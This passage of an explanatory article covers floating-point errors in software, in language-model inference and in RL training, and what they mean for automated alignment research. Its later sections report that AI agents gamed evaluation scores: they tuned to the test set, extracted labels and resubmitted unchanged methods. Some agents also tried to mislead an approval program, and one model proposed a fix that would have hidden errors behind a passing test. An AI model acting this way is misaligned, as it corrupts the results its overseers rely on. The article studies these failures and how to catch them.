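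| Times μ / 2λ | −99,999,999.75 | −100,000,000 |
| Plus μ | 0.25 | 0 |

Only the square root introduces an error, of about 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is less than a tenth of the gap between fp64 numbers near the root. The next step multiplies this error by 50 million, and the last step subtracts nearly everything except the error. For a less convenient value of Z, the computer also has to round y² and the sum. These errors can push the root up to the next fp64 number, which makes x about −3.

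The agent identified numerical precision as the probable cause. It listed a more stable algorithm as one possible fix but did not provide one. The code it sketched replaced any negative sample with 0, which is not a valid Wald sample either.

A later run, transcribed in Anthropic's *Property-Based Testing*, shows why that kind of fix is inadequate. The agent examined the same function, this time with means and scales between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁶. It found samples equal to 0, reported those as the bug, and suspected underflow. It proposed returning the smallest normal fp64 number, 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, instead of 0.

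The report includes ten samples for a mean of 265,150 and a scale of 0.00390625, with the random seed set to 0. Two of them are 0. The seed fixes the random draws, so one can recompute the samples accurately:

| Sample | NumPy's result | Accurate value | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0.001255 | 100% |
| 2nd | 0.024447 | 0.024395 | 0.2% |
| 4th | 0.003951 | 0.004090 | 3.4% |
| 7th | 0.006914 | 0.006745 | 2.5% |

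The accurate value, 0.001255, is far above the underflow limit, so the diagnosis was wrong. The proposed fix would have replaced the first result with another wrong number and left the other three rows unchanged. It would also have made the test pass, hiding the remaining errors from anyone who relied on it.

In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz and colleagues call the model's fix incorrect. They traced the negative samples to cancellation themselves and wrote a more stable formula, which NumPy merged. The NumPy maintainers measured its relative error and found it nearly ten orders of magnitude smaller.

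The repair for the small root of a quadratic also works here, because the two possible samples, x and μ²/x, are the roots of a quadratic equation. Dividing their product, μ², by the larger root gives

x = 2λμ / (2λ + y + √(y² + 4λy)).

All the terms are positive, so nothing cancels. With the numbers above, the result is 2 × 10⁸ / 800,000,004, or 0.25 to eight decimal places.

The bug probably did little practical damage, because few people are likely to need a mean a hundred million times the scale. The case is more useful as an example of what the positivity rule misses. The relative error in x grows roughly with the square of μ/λ. When the mean is a million times the scale, a typical sample can be wrong by several parts in 100,000, but at that ratio a zero or negative sample would require a normal draw above 10, which will never happen in practice. The rule therefore detects the unstable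 formula only where the result has lost almost all its digits. Finding the smaller errors would require comparison with a high-precision reference.

The model identified a rule the function should follow, chose a range of inputs for which the function broke it, and wrote a report that people could check. Finding and fixing the cause required people with numerical expertise. Opus 4.1 dates from August 2025, and current models might well do better. In controlled tests, the newer Opus 4.8 produced acceptable stable rewrites for nearly half of the formulas it attempted.

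### A precision mismatch in Anthropic's servers

In August 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping faults in the software that runs the model. One sent requests to the wrong servers, and another, a faulty configuration, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third began with a mismatch between number formats. The third fault is a numerical bug in production software, but not one that a model wrote or found. Anthropic doesn't attribute any of the code to a model.

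To generate text, Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software discards the least likely tokens and picks at random from the rest. When the temperature setting is zero, it should always pick the most probable token.

On Google's TPU chips, the software calculated these probabilities in bf16. But the part of the chip that processes lists of numbers works natively in fp32, so the compiler, XLA, was allowed to run some operations in fp32 for speed. As a result, steps that should have identified the same token as most probable used slightly different numbers.

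A simplified example, which is not Anthropic's code, shows how a token can disappear this way. Suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.4012. Between 0.25 and 0.5, bf16 numbers are about 0.002 apart, so 0.4012 rounds to 0.4004. If one step finds the maximum in fp32, it gets 0.4012. If the next step keeps only tokens whose bf16 probability is at least that large, it compares 0.4004 with 0.4012 and discards the most probable token, which it would have kept if both steps had used the same format.

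Anthropic noticed in December 2024 that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero, and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the sampling code to fix a precision problem they believed was the cause, and removed the workaround.

The workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in the compiler, which caused the bad answers in August after the repair of the precision mismatch exposed it. The software used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable tokens. This method may make mistakes among the least likely tokens but should never lose the likeliest. The compiler bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes (the number of requests processed together) and model configurations.

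The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic does not say how many requests it affected. The widely quoted peak of 16% of Sonnet 4 requests refers to the separate routing fault.

The bug was hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and the behaviour changed with the surrounding operations and with whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not detect the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a wrong token need not change the final result. The evaluations were also noisy, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could inspect.

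Anthropic switched to an exact method for finding the top tokens and moved some other operations to fp32, accepting a small loss of speed. It also developed evaluations that distinguish working from broken implementations more reliably, and decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It does not say that either of these evaluation changes would have caught the bug.

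A more direct test would probably have caught the bug. The most probable token must always be among the candidates, and a program can check that rule at each step without judging the quality of the answer. Comparing the selected tokens with those selected on a CPU should also have worked, because Anthropic found that its short program for reproducing the bug gave correct results on CPUs. Either test would have needed to run on the production configuration with many batch sizes, since the bug appeared only under particular conditions.

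### The bugs that nobody counted

Case reports like the one about NumPy show that a model can find a real numerical bug in mature software, but not what share of such bugs it finds. The agent wrote no report for 147 of the 933 modules, and nobody knows how many of those had no bugs. It may also have missed bugs in the modules it did report on.

The selection of cases for publication makes this harder to judge. In a second round with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Maaz and colleagues had three experts review each high-priority bug and dropped it if any of them was unsure. This spared maintainers false alarms but favours bugs with an obvious symptom. An expert with about an hour for the review can easily confirm that a positive distribution should not produce −3, but is more likely to be unsure whether a result is wrong in the fifth digit, because checking that takes a reference calculation.

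The cases also don't show that a language model was necessary. Rathnasuriya and colleagues used a conventional tool to find numerical bugs in established libraries. Running both kinds of tool on the same libraries would show whether a language model can use a function's intended behavior to find bugs that a conventional search misses.

Measuring a miss rate requires software whose bugs are already known. One could run the agent on old versions of NumPy, SciPy and GSL and count how many of the 269 bugs from the 2017 study it finds. But the bug reports are public, so a model may have seen them in training and could recall a bug instead of discovering it. Bugs fixed after the model's training data ends would make a fairer test.

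## How much rounding changes the results of language-model experiments

A program without bugs can still give different results on different hardware, because the hardware affects the order of operations and therefore the rounding. Language-model experiments are especially sensitive to this because each token a model generates depends on all the earlier ones, so one different token can change everything after it.

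### From summation order to different text

To choose a token, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and applies softmax. The scores depend on many long sums. Changing the number of GPUs or the batch size can change the order in which the GPUs add the numbers, which changes the rounding and shifts the scores slightly.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show how this can change the text. Two bf16 runs of the same prompt had produced identical text up to this point:

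| Next token | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| have | 43.91% | 46.65% |
| need | 3.18% | 3.39% |

The ratio of "know" to "have" fell from 1.133 to 1, while the ratio of "have" to "need" hardly changed, so only the score for "know" seems to have moved. Softmax exponentiates the scores, and 1.133 is about e^0.125, so that score fell by about 0.125. The gap between adjacent bf16 numbers (one ULP) is exactly 0.125 between 16 and 32, a plausible range for such scores.

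Both runs used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so one continued with "know" and the other with "have". From then on, the model was continuing two different texts.

### Accuracy on twelve hardware settings

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems. They ran each model with greedy decoding in twelve settings, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the settings, in percentage points. AIME 2024 has 30 problems from a US mathematics contest, and MATH500 has 500.

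| Model | AIME bf16 | MATH500 bf16 | AIME fp16 | MATH500 fp16 | AIME fp32 | MATH500 fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 1.04 | 5.74 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 1.59 | 6.00 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.13 |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 9% variation in accuracy" is the standard deviation in the top left cell, so the gap between the best and worst settings was larger. The 9% figure is also close to the maximum expected from random changes, since the standard deviation on 30 problems would be 9.1 points if every answer were an independent coin toss.

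The two DeepSeek models reason at length before answering, which gives small rounding differences more chances to change a token. For the first model, the standard deviation of answer length on AIME problems averaged about 9,200 tokens in bf16. Rounding therefore affects studies that try to shorten a model's reasoning as well as studies of accuracy.

The generated text was clearly more stable in fp16 than in bf16, although accuracy did not always vary less. On MATH500, the first DeepSeek model's answers differed between at least two of the twelve settings for 99.6% of problems in bf16, 86% in fp16 and 5.8% in fp32. The first difference came after an average of 65 tokens in bf16, 395 in fp16 and 1,826 in fp32.

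Yuan and colleagues recommend fp32 for single greedy runs. Their method LayerCast saves memory by storing the model's weights in bf16 and converting each one to fp32 just before using it. It was about as stable as ordinary fp32 and used 34% less memory, but it is still slow because GPUs are built mainly for fast 16-bit arithmetic.

### A one-point difference between two models

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and reports that its MATH500 score has risen from 87% to 88%, based on one greedy bf16 run of each version. Yuan and colleagues measured these scores for the unmodified model on A100 GPUs:

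| | Batch size 8 | Batch size 16 | Batch size 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GPUs | 87.0% | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| 4 GPUs | 85.4% | 88.6% | 87.0% |

The six scores form 15 pairs, and nine of those pairs differ by at least one point. Two scores for the same model would therefore often differ by as much as the scores for the new and old versions.

The standard deviation of these scores is 1.14 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.14, or 1.6 points. If the researcher averages k settings for each version, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 1.14 × √(2/k). The researcher would need about 11 settings per version for a one-point gain to be twice that standard deviation.

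In fp32 the model scored between 86.6% and 87.0% in all six settings, so rounding could hardly explain a one-point gain. But a repeatable score may still be unrepresentative. On AIME, the model solved 13 of 30 problems in every fp32 setting and between 11 and 16 in bf16. The identical fp32 scores are in effect a single sample, and a small change to the prompt might have given 11 or 16 in fp32 too. Using fp32 also doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the limited number of questions. A different set of 500 problems of the same kind would typically change the score by about 1.5 points.

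The alternative is to have the model sample tokens according to their probabilities and to average many answers. Yuan and colleagues repeated their tests this way and attribute most of the remaining spread across settings to limited precision, but their results don't clearly support that. With 16 answers to each AIME problem, the spread was at most 1.9 points, and random sampling alone could produce up to 2.3. With 64 answers, the first DeepSeek model's scores varied more in fp32 than in bf16. Rounding seems to act mainly like a new random seed here, preventing exact repetition but adding little to the variation that sampling already causes.

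### Uncertain tokens and flipped answers

Rounding changes a token's probability most when that probability is not close to 0 or 1. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities in bf16 for four models on four types of accelerator. They ran each test prompt 50 times alongside other prompts and compared the runs up to the first differing token. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, mostly because they were close to 0. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied much more in all four models.

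Softmax explains this pattern. If the score of a token with probability p changes by a small amount δ, its probability changes by about p(1 − p)δ. A change of 0.125 moves a probability of 50% to 53.1%, but a probability of 99% only to 99.1%. Fu and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers could estimate an experiment's sensitivity to rounding from the token probabilities of a single run.

Fu and colleagues also found more variation with larger batches, whereas Yuan and colleagues found slightly less. The two studies varied different things: Fu and colleagues ran other prompts alongside the test prompt on a single device, while Yuan and colleagues compared different numbers and types of GPU. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) adds that the variation can disappear by accident at particular sizes, for example with sequences of 512 tokens. A published rate of token changes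 therefore means little without the sequence length and batch size. The 2026 study also trained models to separate competing tokens more clearly, which cut token changes by 35% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, measured how often the final answer changes. They gave five models 4,500 medical, legal and financial questions on three types of GPU and compared the answers with an fp32 reference:

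| Method | Answers that differed from the reference |
|---|---|
| bf16 | 8.0% to 16.5% |
| fp16 | 3.8% to 6.0% |
| HEAL | 0.06% to 0.10% |
| fp32 | at most 0.01% |

Most GPU kernels calculate in fp32 but round their results to 16 bits before passing them on. Zhu and colleagues traced most of the error to this rounding. To check, they ran a model entirely in fp32 and cut the results passed between kernels to a chosen number of bits. Fewer answers changed when they kept more bits.

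Their remedy, HEAL, preserves more precision at these points. It stores the intermediate values that the model needs for later tokens as scaled 16-bit integers, which have no exponent bits. For large matrix products, it splits each input into two fp16 numbers, one for the main part and one for the remainder. On an H100 GPU, Qwen3-14B took 42 milliseconds per token in bf16, 92 with HEAL and 547 in fp32 with LayerCast.

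A flip rate of 10% usually changes accuracy by less than 10 points, because some answers change from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. If a share f of N answers changes, with both directions equally likely, accuracy typically shifts by √(f/N). For f = 10%, that is 5.8 points on 30 questions, 1.4 points on 500 and 0.5 points on 4,500. Zhu and colleagues note that many flips occurred on questions where the model wavered between options or never reached a clear answer, especially at higher precision. Questions that are easy for the model would probably give a lower flip rate.

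### Random scatter and consistent bias

The calculation above assumes that rounding is as likely to help as to hurt. Such errors scatter randomly, so repeated runs reveal them and averaging reduces them. A consistent bias shifts every run in the same direction, so repeated runs can agree closely on a wrong result. Detecting it requires a comparison with something that doesn't share the bias, such as a higher-precision run.

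When a trained model answers questions, the evidence mostly suggests that rounding moves scores up or down without a consistent direction. Zhu and colleagues report that HEAL does not systematically change accuracy. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model in three formats. On AIME 2024 with long answers, it scored 29.9% in bf16, 30.9% in fp16 and 28.4% in fp32, and no format was best on all four of their tests.

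Random variation can make one number format look consistently more accurate than another. When Yuan and colleagues sampled four answers per MATH500 problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, all six bf16 scores (84.4% to 85.2%) were higher than all six fp32 scores (83.7% to 84.0%). But the six fp32 scores provide little more evidence than one, because fp32 with a fixed random seed gives nearly the same answers in every setting. For the other DeepSeek model, the two formats' averages were almost equal, at 90.7% and 90.8%.

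### When generation and training disagree

Bias is a more serious problem in reinforcement learning, which alternates between generating answers and updating the model. For speed, most systems generate the answers with one program, such as vLLM, and compute the updates with another. Both load the same weights but round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. The difference tends to be worse in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a small change in a score can activate different parts.

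The correct update averages R(y) ∇log π(y) over answers y drawn from the trainer's distribution π, where R is the reward. The answers come from the generator's distribution μ, so the average is biased. Multiplying each term by π(y)/μ(y) would remove the bias, but this ratio is a product over all the tokens, so small differences per token build up. *Relax* (2026) reports an average difference in log-probability of 0.0122 per token in bf16 and 0.0016 in fp16. If the differences were independent, the trainer's and generator's probabilities for a 5,000-token answer would typically differ by a factor of about 2.4 in bf16 and by 12% in fp16.

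Qi and colleagues trained a model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve 20% to 80% of the time, so a sound method should get close to 100%. In bf16, a standard algorithm peaked at 73% in one framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. The only correction that stayed stable in bf16 reached 95%. With fp16 in both programs, even a simple algorithm reached 99%.

The algorithms performed very differently in bf16 but were almost indistinguishable in fp16. A researcher who compared them only in bf16 could have concluded that some learn better, when they differed mainly in how well they tolerated rounding. More bf16 runs would have made that mistaken conclusion look better supported.

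*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the cause more cleanly by introducing VeXact, a generator whose token probabilities match the trainer's to the last bit. During training, a 30-billion-parameter model's reward on test problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067 with an ordinary generator but rose to 0.534 with VeXact. Besides adding noise, the mismatch distorted the updates differently for rewarded and penalised answers. In the first ten training steps of a separate experiment, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction with the ordinary generator, compared with none with VeXact.

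A smaller experiment shows the difference between bias and scatter. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on number puzzles, with three runs of each method. The model reached 46.5% accuracy with a bf16 generator, but only 26.4% with an 8-bit generator and no correction. The models trained with the uncorrected 8-bit generator also ended up about 13 times as far from the bf16-trained models as those were from one another. The numerical part of the mismatch stayed nearly constant during training, so it biased each update by a similar amount. Subtracting its main effect brought accuracy back to 46.5%.

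Stable training does not always require more precision. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, found that training was stable when both programs rounded intermediate results at the same points, even if both rounded often, and collapsed when only one program rounded at those points. Keeping a few of the trainer's intermediate values in fp32 during the step that encodes token positions prevented collapse in all four models they tested. In one model, this reduced the measured mismatch by only 3.4%, so the average size of the mismatch is a poor guide to its effect. They also found that values at the affected points are not spread evenly between neighbouring bf16 numbers, so their rounding errors may not cancel as random errors would, although nobody has shown that this causes the collapses.

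Some researchers do not regard precision as the root cause. *Beyond Precision* (2026) treats the mismatch as part of a wider instability in training and prevents collapse by reducing the learning rate when answers suddenly get longer. In the *Relax* experiment, bf16 training did not collapse. The fp16 run improved sooner, but the final rewards were almost the same. The VeXact comparison shows that mismatch alone can ruin a training run, but whether it does depends on the rest of the set-up.

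### Effects on safety evaluations

Nearly all of these results come from tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The medical and legal questions that Zhu and colleagues used cover high-stakes subjects, but they test professional knowledge, not whether a model behaves safely.

In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether batch size changes a model's decision to refuse a harmful request. In three small models, the label assigned by an automatic scorer changed for 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of ordinary questions. But when Kadadekar read 63 of the changed cases, only 17 were real changes in behaviour. Most of the others were reworded refusals that the scorer had misjudged. The corrected rate was about 0.16%. In a larger study of 15 models, safety answers changed about as often as ordinary ones.

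The direction of the changes differed between studies. Across the 15 models, 159 answers changed from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. In a third study, which varied the other prompts in the batch, 28 of 31 changes were towards unsafe answers. That study detected no overall effect, but it could have missed one smaller than 4.7 percentage points.

Rounding seems to be the cause of these changes. Kadadekar reran 55 cases whose labels had changed, and 22 changed again with the standard software. None changed with kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size.

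An effect of this size is negligible for most refusal tests. In a test with 500 harmful prompts, 0.16% is less than one answer. The effect matters when the events being counted are rare. If one model complies with two of the 500 requests and another with three, rounding alone could account for the difference. None of these studies measured deception, sabotage or long tasks by AI agents, where an early change can affect many more later steps.

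## What numerical errors imply for trusting automated alignment research

A rounding error that changes about one refusal in 600 hardly matters to a researcher who runs a single evaluation and reads the output. It could matter more when AI agents run hundreds of experiments, keep the ones with the best scores and write the summaries. Parts of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, now work this way. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents reviewed the literature, repaired their GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments and robustness checks. People helped mostly with logistics, such as providing login details.

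### Two studies of automated alignment researchers

Two Anthropic studies tested agents on alignment problems with a measurable score. The first dates from April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked agents to find ways of training a strong model using only the labels of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

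PGR = (method's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (ceiling − weak model's accuracy),

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the strong model when trained on correct labels. If the weak model scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, a method with 64.6% accuracy would have a PGR of 0.23 and one with 79.4% a PGR of 0.97. The accuracies are invented, but the two PGRs are the study's main results. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

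The agents also gamed the score. They could submit predictions to the scoring server without limit, which let them tune their methods to the test set. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many random seeds, kept the best model and used it to train the next one. Agents also changed single predictions and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct labels. On a mathematics task, one agent ignored the weak model and chose the most common answer to each problem. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified such entries.

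The best method transferred well to mathematics (0.94) and less well to coding (0.47). The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When the team tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with production software, the gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic calls this method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78. They suspect the gain was small because they used too simple a way of reading the model's preferences, and their account contains no evidence of a numerical error.

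In the second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 retrain small models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and each method could train a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks.

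For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further tests also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. On all seven failures for which experienced researchers had proposed ideas, the agents beat the best human idea, although the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. In an early test closer to production, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model.

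A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 submitted methods (2.4%) as cheating, and the team excluded them. The most common trick, in 26 cases, was to resubmit an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten methods imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data, and eight involved attempts to mislead the program that approved proposals.

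### Profiting from noise

The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, saw the same behaviour in its own experiments, described in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. Each run used four to six Claude agents for about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions. In one run, an agent decided that the score was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row. The researcher in charge knew the task well but did not notice this until the team analysed the logs.

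In another run, the agents had to collect evidence for a blog post, which a language model graded. All of them eventually resubmitted the same text to exploit the grader's inconsistency, and the post had barely changed after about 150 submissions. In the team's most successful run, the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately. They could not raise it further, so they designed harder tests and improved their methods on those.

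If several submissions are equally good and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the top score of ten will be about 1.5 points too high, and the top score of 150 about 2.6 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their top scores, each of which is the best of roughly 150.

Rounding, random sampling and inconsistent graders all contribute to the noise, and neither team measured how much each adds. If an evaluator used fixed random seeds and always added numbers in the same order, an unchanged model would get the same score every time, so an agent couldn't gain by resubmitting it. But the agent could still change a training seed or a minor setting, and each nearly identical model would have a new chance of scoring high by luck.

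The formula for the score can magnify small errors too. Chen and colleagues compute, for each benchmark, the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

c = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

They then take the geometric mean over the benchmarks, which is 0 if any benchmark fails to improve. Suppose four benchmarks have baselines of 50%, and a method scores 75% on three of them and 50% on the fourth. The fractions are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the overall score is 0. If the fourth score rises to 50.5%, which is one more correct answer in 200, its fraction becomes 0.01 and the overall score rises to 0.19. The overall score is ill-conditioned near the baseline, but much steadier for a method that clearly improves every benchmark.

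### The argument that errors will go unnoticed

Lucky scores are a fairly visible problem, since an auditor can find repeated submissions in the logs. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, are more concerned about errors that look like good research. Writing from the UK AI Security Institute, they set deliberate sabotage aside and argue that honest agents could still convince people that a dangerous model is safe. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

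1. The aim of the research is an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal.
2. The assessment depends on judgements that have no clear test and that people often get wrong, such as how much an honesty test on a small model says about a larger one. The research will therefore contain systematic errors that nobody notices.
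3. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
4. Agents make mistakes unlike those of people, and reviewers may not think to look for them.
5. Agents share weights, data and training methods, so their mistakes tend to occur together.
6. In most sciences, later work corrects such errors. In alignment, a developer might deploy a dangerous model first.

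They add that agents produce more research than people can review carefully. The argument is mainly about judgement, so it doesn't necessarily apply to floating-point arithmetic.

### Whether experiment code is easy to check

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a scale from "crisp" to "fuzzy". A task is crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the correct answer, and they give writing code for an experiment as an example. In principle, judging numerical accuracy is as crisp as a task can be, because a sum has one correct value and a computer can calculate it to any number of digits.

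Programmers often don't test numerical results. In *InfraDev*, Deng, Ruan and colleagues (2026) asked six models to reproduce 36 large changes to Megatron-LM, vLLM and verl, three widely used programs for training and running language models. For 24 of the changes, none of the original tests checked a numerical result. Of the models' 216 submissions, 102 passed the original tests, but 33 of those failed when the team added hidden tests. Many of the failures were unrelated to arithmetic. For instance, some submissions didn't save the memory they were supposed to.

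An experiment is harder to test than a known software change because nobody knows the result in advance. If a program reports that a new training method lowers a model's rate of deceptive answers from 30% to 22%, the researcher has no reference result to show that the second figure should be 25%. The researcher can check parts of the program, such as its softmax or its averages, but has to decide which parts to check, on which inputs and with what tolerance. Bowkis and colleagues make the more general point that tasks which appear crisp contain many judgement calls, for example about how to interpret a model's behaviour in a test.

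The August study's code review was unusually careful but did not target numerical errors. One monitor checked whether a method broke the rules on training data. Another compared the code with the agent's written description and rejected any material difference. An unstable variance formula would probably pass both, because it is algebraically equivalent to the variance in the description.

An earlier version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* described the task as comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The later version refers instead to benchmarks specified in advance. That wording is easier to defend because a benchmark is a program and can return a wrong number.

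So the second premise holds for numerical errors, but for a different reason. A numerical error goes unnoticed because the program gives no warning and nobody has run the calculation that would reveal it, whereas people may be unable to tell whether a fuzzy judgement is right.

### Which errors survive selection

The third premise is about training on human approval. Nobody seems to have tested whether such training makes numerical errors harder to spot, but selecting code by score has a similar effect and is already common. A search for faster GPU kernels can favour code that skips a numerical safeguard, and an alignment experiment that searches for safer models can favour code that fails to count unsafe answers.

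Suppose a program marks an answer as sycophantic if the model gives the false statement a higher log-probability than the true one. If a training method makes some of these log-probabilities NaN, the comparison evaluates to false and the program counts those answers as honest, so the method looks like an improvement. This example is hypothetical, but the August study used some scorers that compare log-probabilities. Its separate check on general capability would probably reject a model that returned NaN everywhere, but it might miss one that did so only on rare inputs.

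Agents also tend to investigate bad results more than good ones. Wen and colleagues give the example of a method whose PGR was negative because its gradients, which determine each training update, had grown out of control. An agent can find the cause in the training logs, change the settings and try again. It has no similar reason to look for a fault in a method that has reached the top of the leaderboard.

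Errors that lower a score can still mislead. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), an agent ran out of memory and concluded that its method didn't scale. The cause was a large matrix the program didn't need, and the method worked well without it. A numerical error could likewise make an agent abandon a good idea, though that is less dangerous than producing false evidence of safety.

Selecting results by score can concentrate errors. Suppose that agents run 200 experiments, 5% have a numerical fault, and the checks catch 60% of the faults. Ten experiments are faulty, and four of them, or 2% of the total, go undetected. If two of those four score high enough to reach the top ten because of their faults, then 20% of the results that a person is likely to read are wrong.

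The 5% is an assumption, chosen because it lies within the 4% to 10% estimated for accepted GPU kernels. The true rate for alignment experiments could be much lower or higher.

Retesting the best methods with different code reduces the problem. The August study retested its best methods on larger models and with Petri, an auditing tool that tests a model in simulated conversations. A fault in one benchmark's scoring code would be unlikely to produce a gain in all of these tests, but a fault in the software that generates every answer could.

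### Unfamiliar mistakes

Bowkis and colleagues imagine an unfamiliar mistake in which an agent names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that.

Deng and colleagues examined 180 numerical code submissions from five models and found that 24 computed wrong values. All 24 used a wrong algorithm, and none failed through loss of precision alone. In the team's experience as developers, getting the algorithm right is relatively easy and matching the precision is the hard part. A reviewer with the same experience might look for rounding problems and overlook a wrong formula.

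This comparison is limited because the team did not measure human error rates, and its tests may have missed losses of precision that occur only for unusual inputs. The team also used a separate category for numerical mismatches that appeared only under particular conditions, such as one execution mode. Thirty-five submissions had an error in that category, though not all of those errors were numerical.

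The wrong algorithms were not especially strange either. One submission returned a loss of 19.95 when the correct value was 0, which any reviewer who knew the correct value would notice. The team's example of an algorithm error is adding up gradients from several processors instead of averaging them, which makes the gradients eight times too large with eight processors. Adam, a common training algorithm, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so training might still look normal. People make this mistake too. The other numerical errors documented in model-written code, such as unstable variance formulas and misplaced padding in softmax, are also mostly familiar, so the fourth premise has little support here.

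### Correlated mistakes and shared code

If agents make the same mistakes, agreement between them is weak evidence that their results are correct. Deng and colleagues found that most of the models they tested shared two thirds of the errors. Two earlier studies summarised in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that models from different companies give the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

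*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. Some of this correlation would be expected even between forecasters with nothing in common, because every sensible forecast is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises the related objection that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose two models each answer 95% of easy questions and 35% of hard ones correctly, and half of the questions are hard. Each model is wrong 35% of the time. Ignoring difficulty, one would expect both to be wrong on 0.35², or about 12%, of the questions. But if their errors are independent among questions of equal difficulty, both will be wrong on about 21%.

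When one model checks another, it misses many of the same errors, which is a problem whatever the cause. But the remedy depends on the cause. If some errors are hard to see in code, switching to another company's model will help less than switching to another method, such as running the calculation at higher precision.

AI reviewers also overlap only partly in the errors they catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked several AI systems to find them. The best system found 71 and the worst 30, but together they found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The study did not measure false alarms, and errors in psychology papers are quite different from errors in numerical code.

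Agents can also share a numerical fault because they run the same code. Two copies of the same routine will overflow on the same input, even if the agents using them are very different. In the April study, all nine agents shared functions for training and running models, and they could download one another's programs. In the August study, agents could extend one another's code, and a single evaluation program scored every method. Their methods were also often similar. On sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

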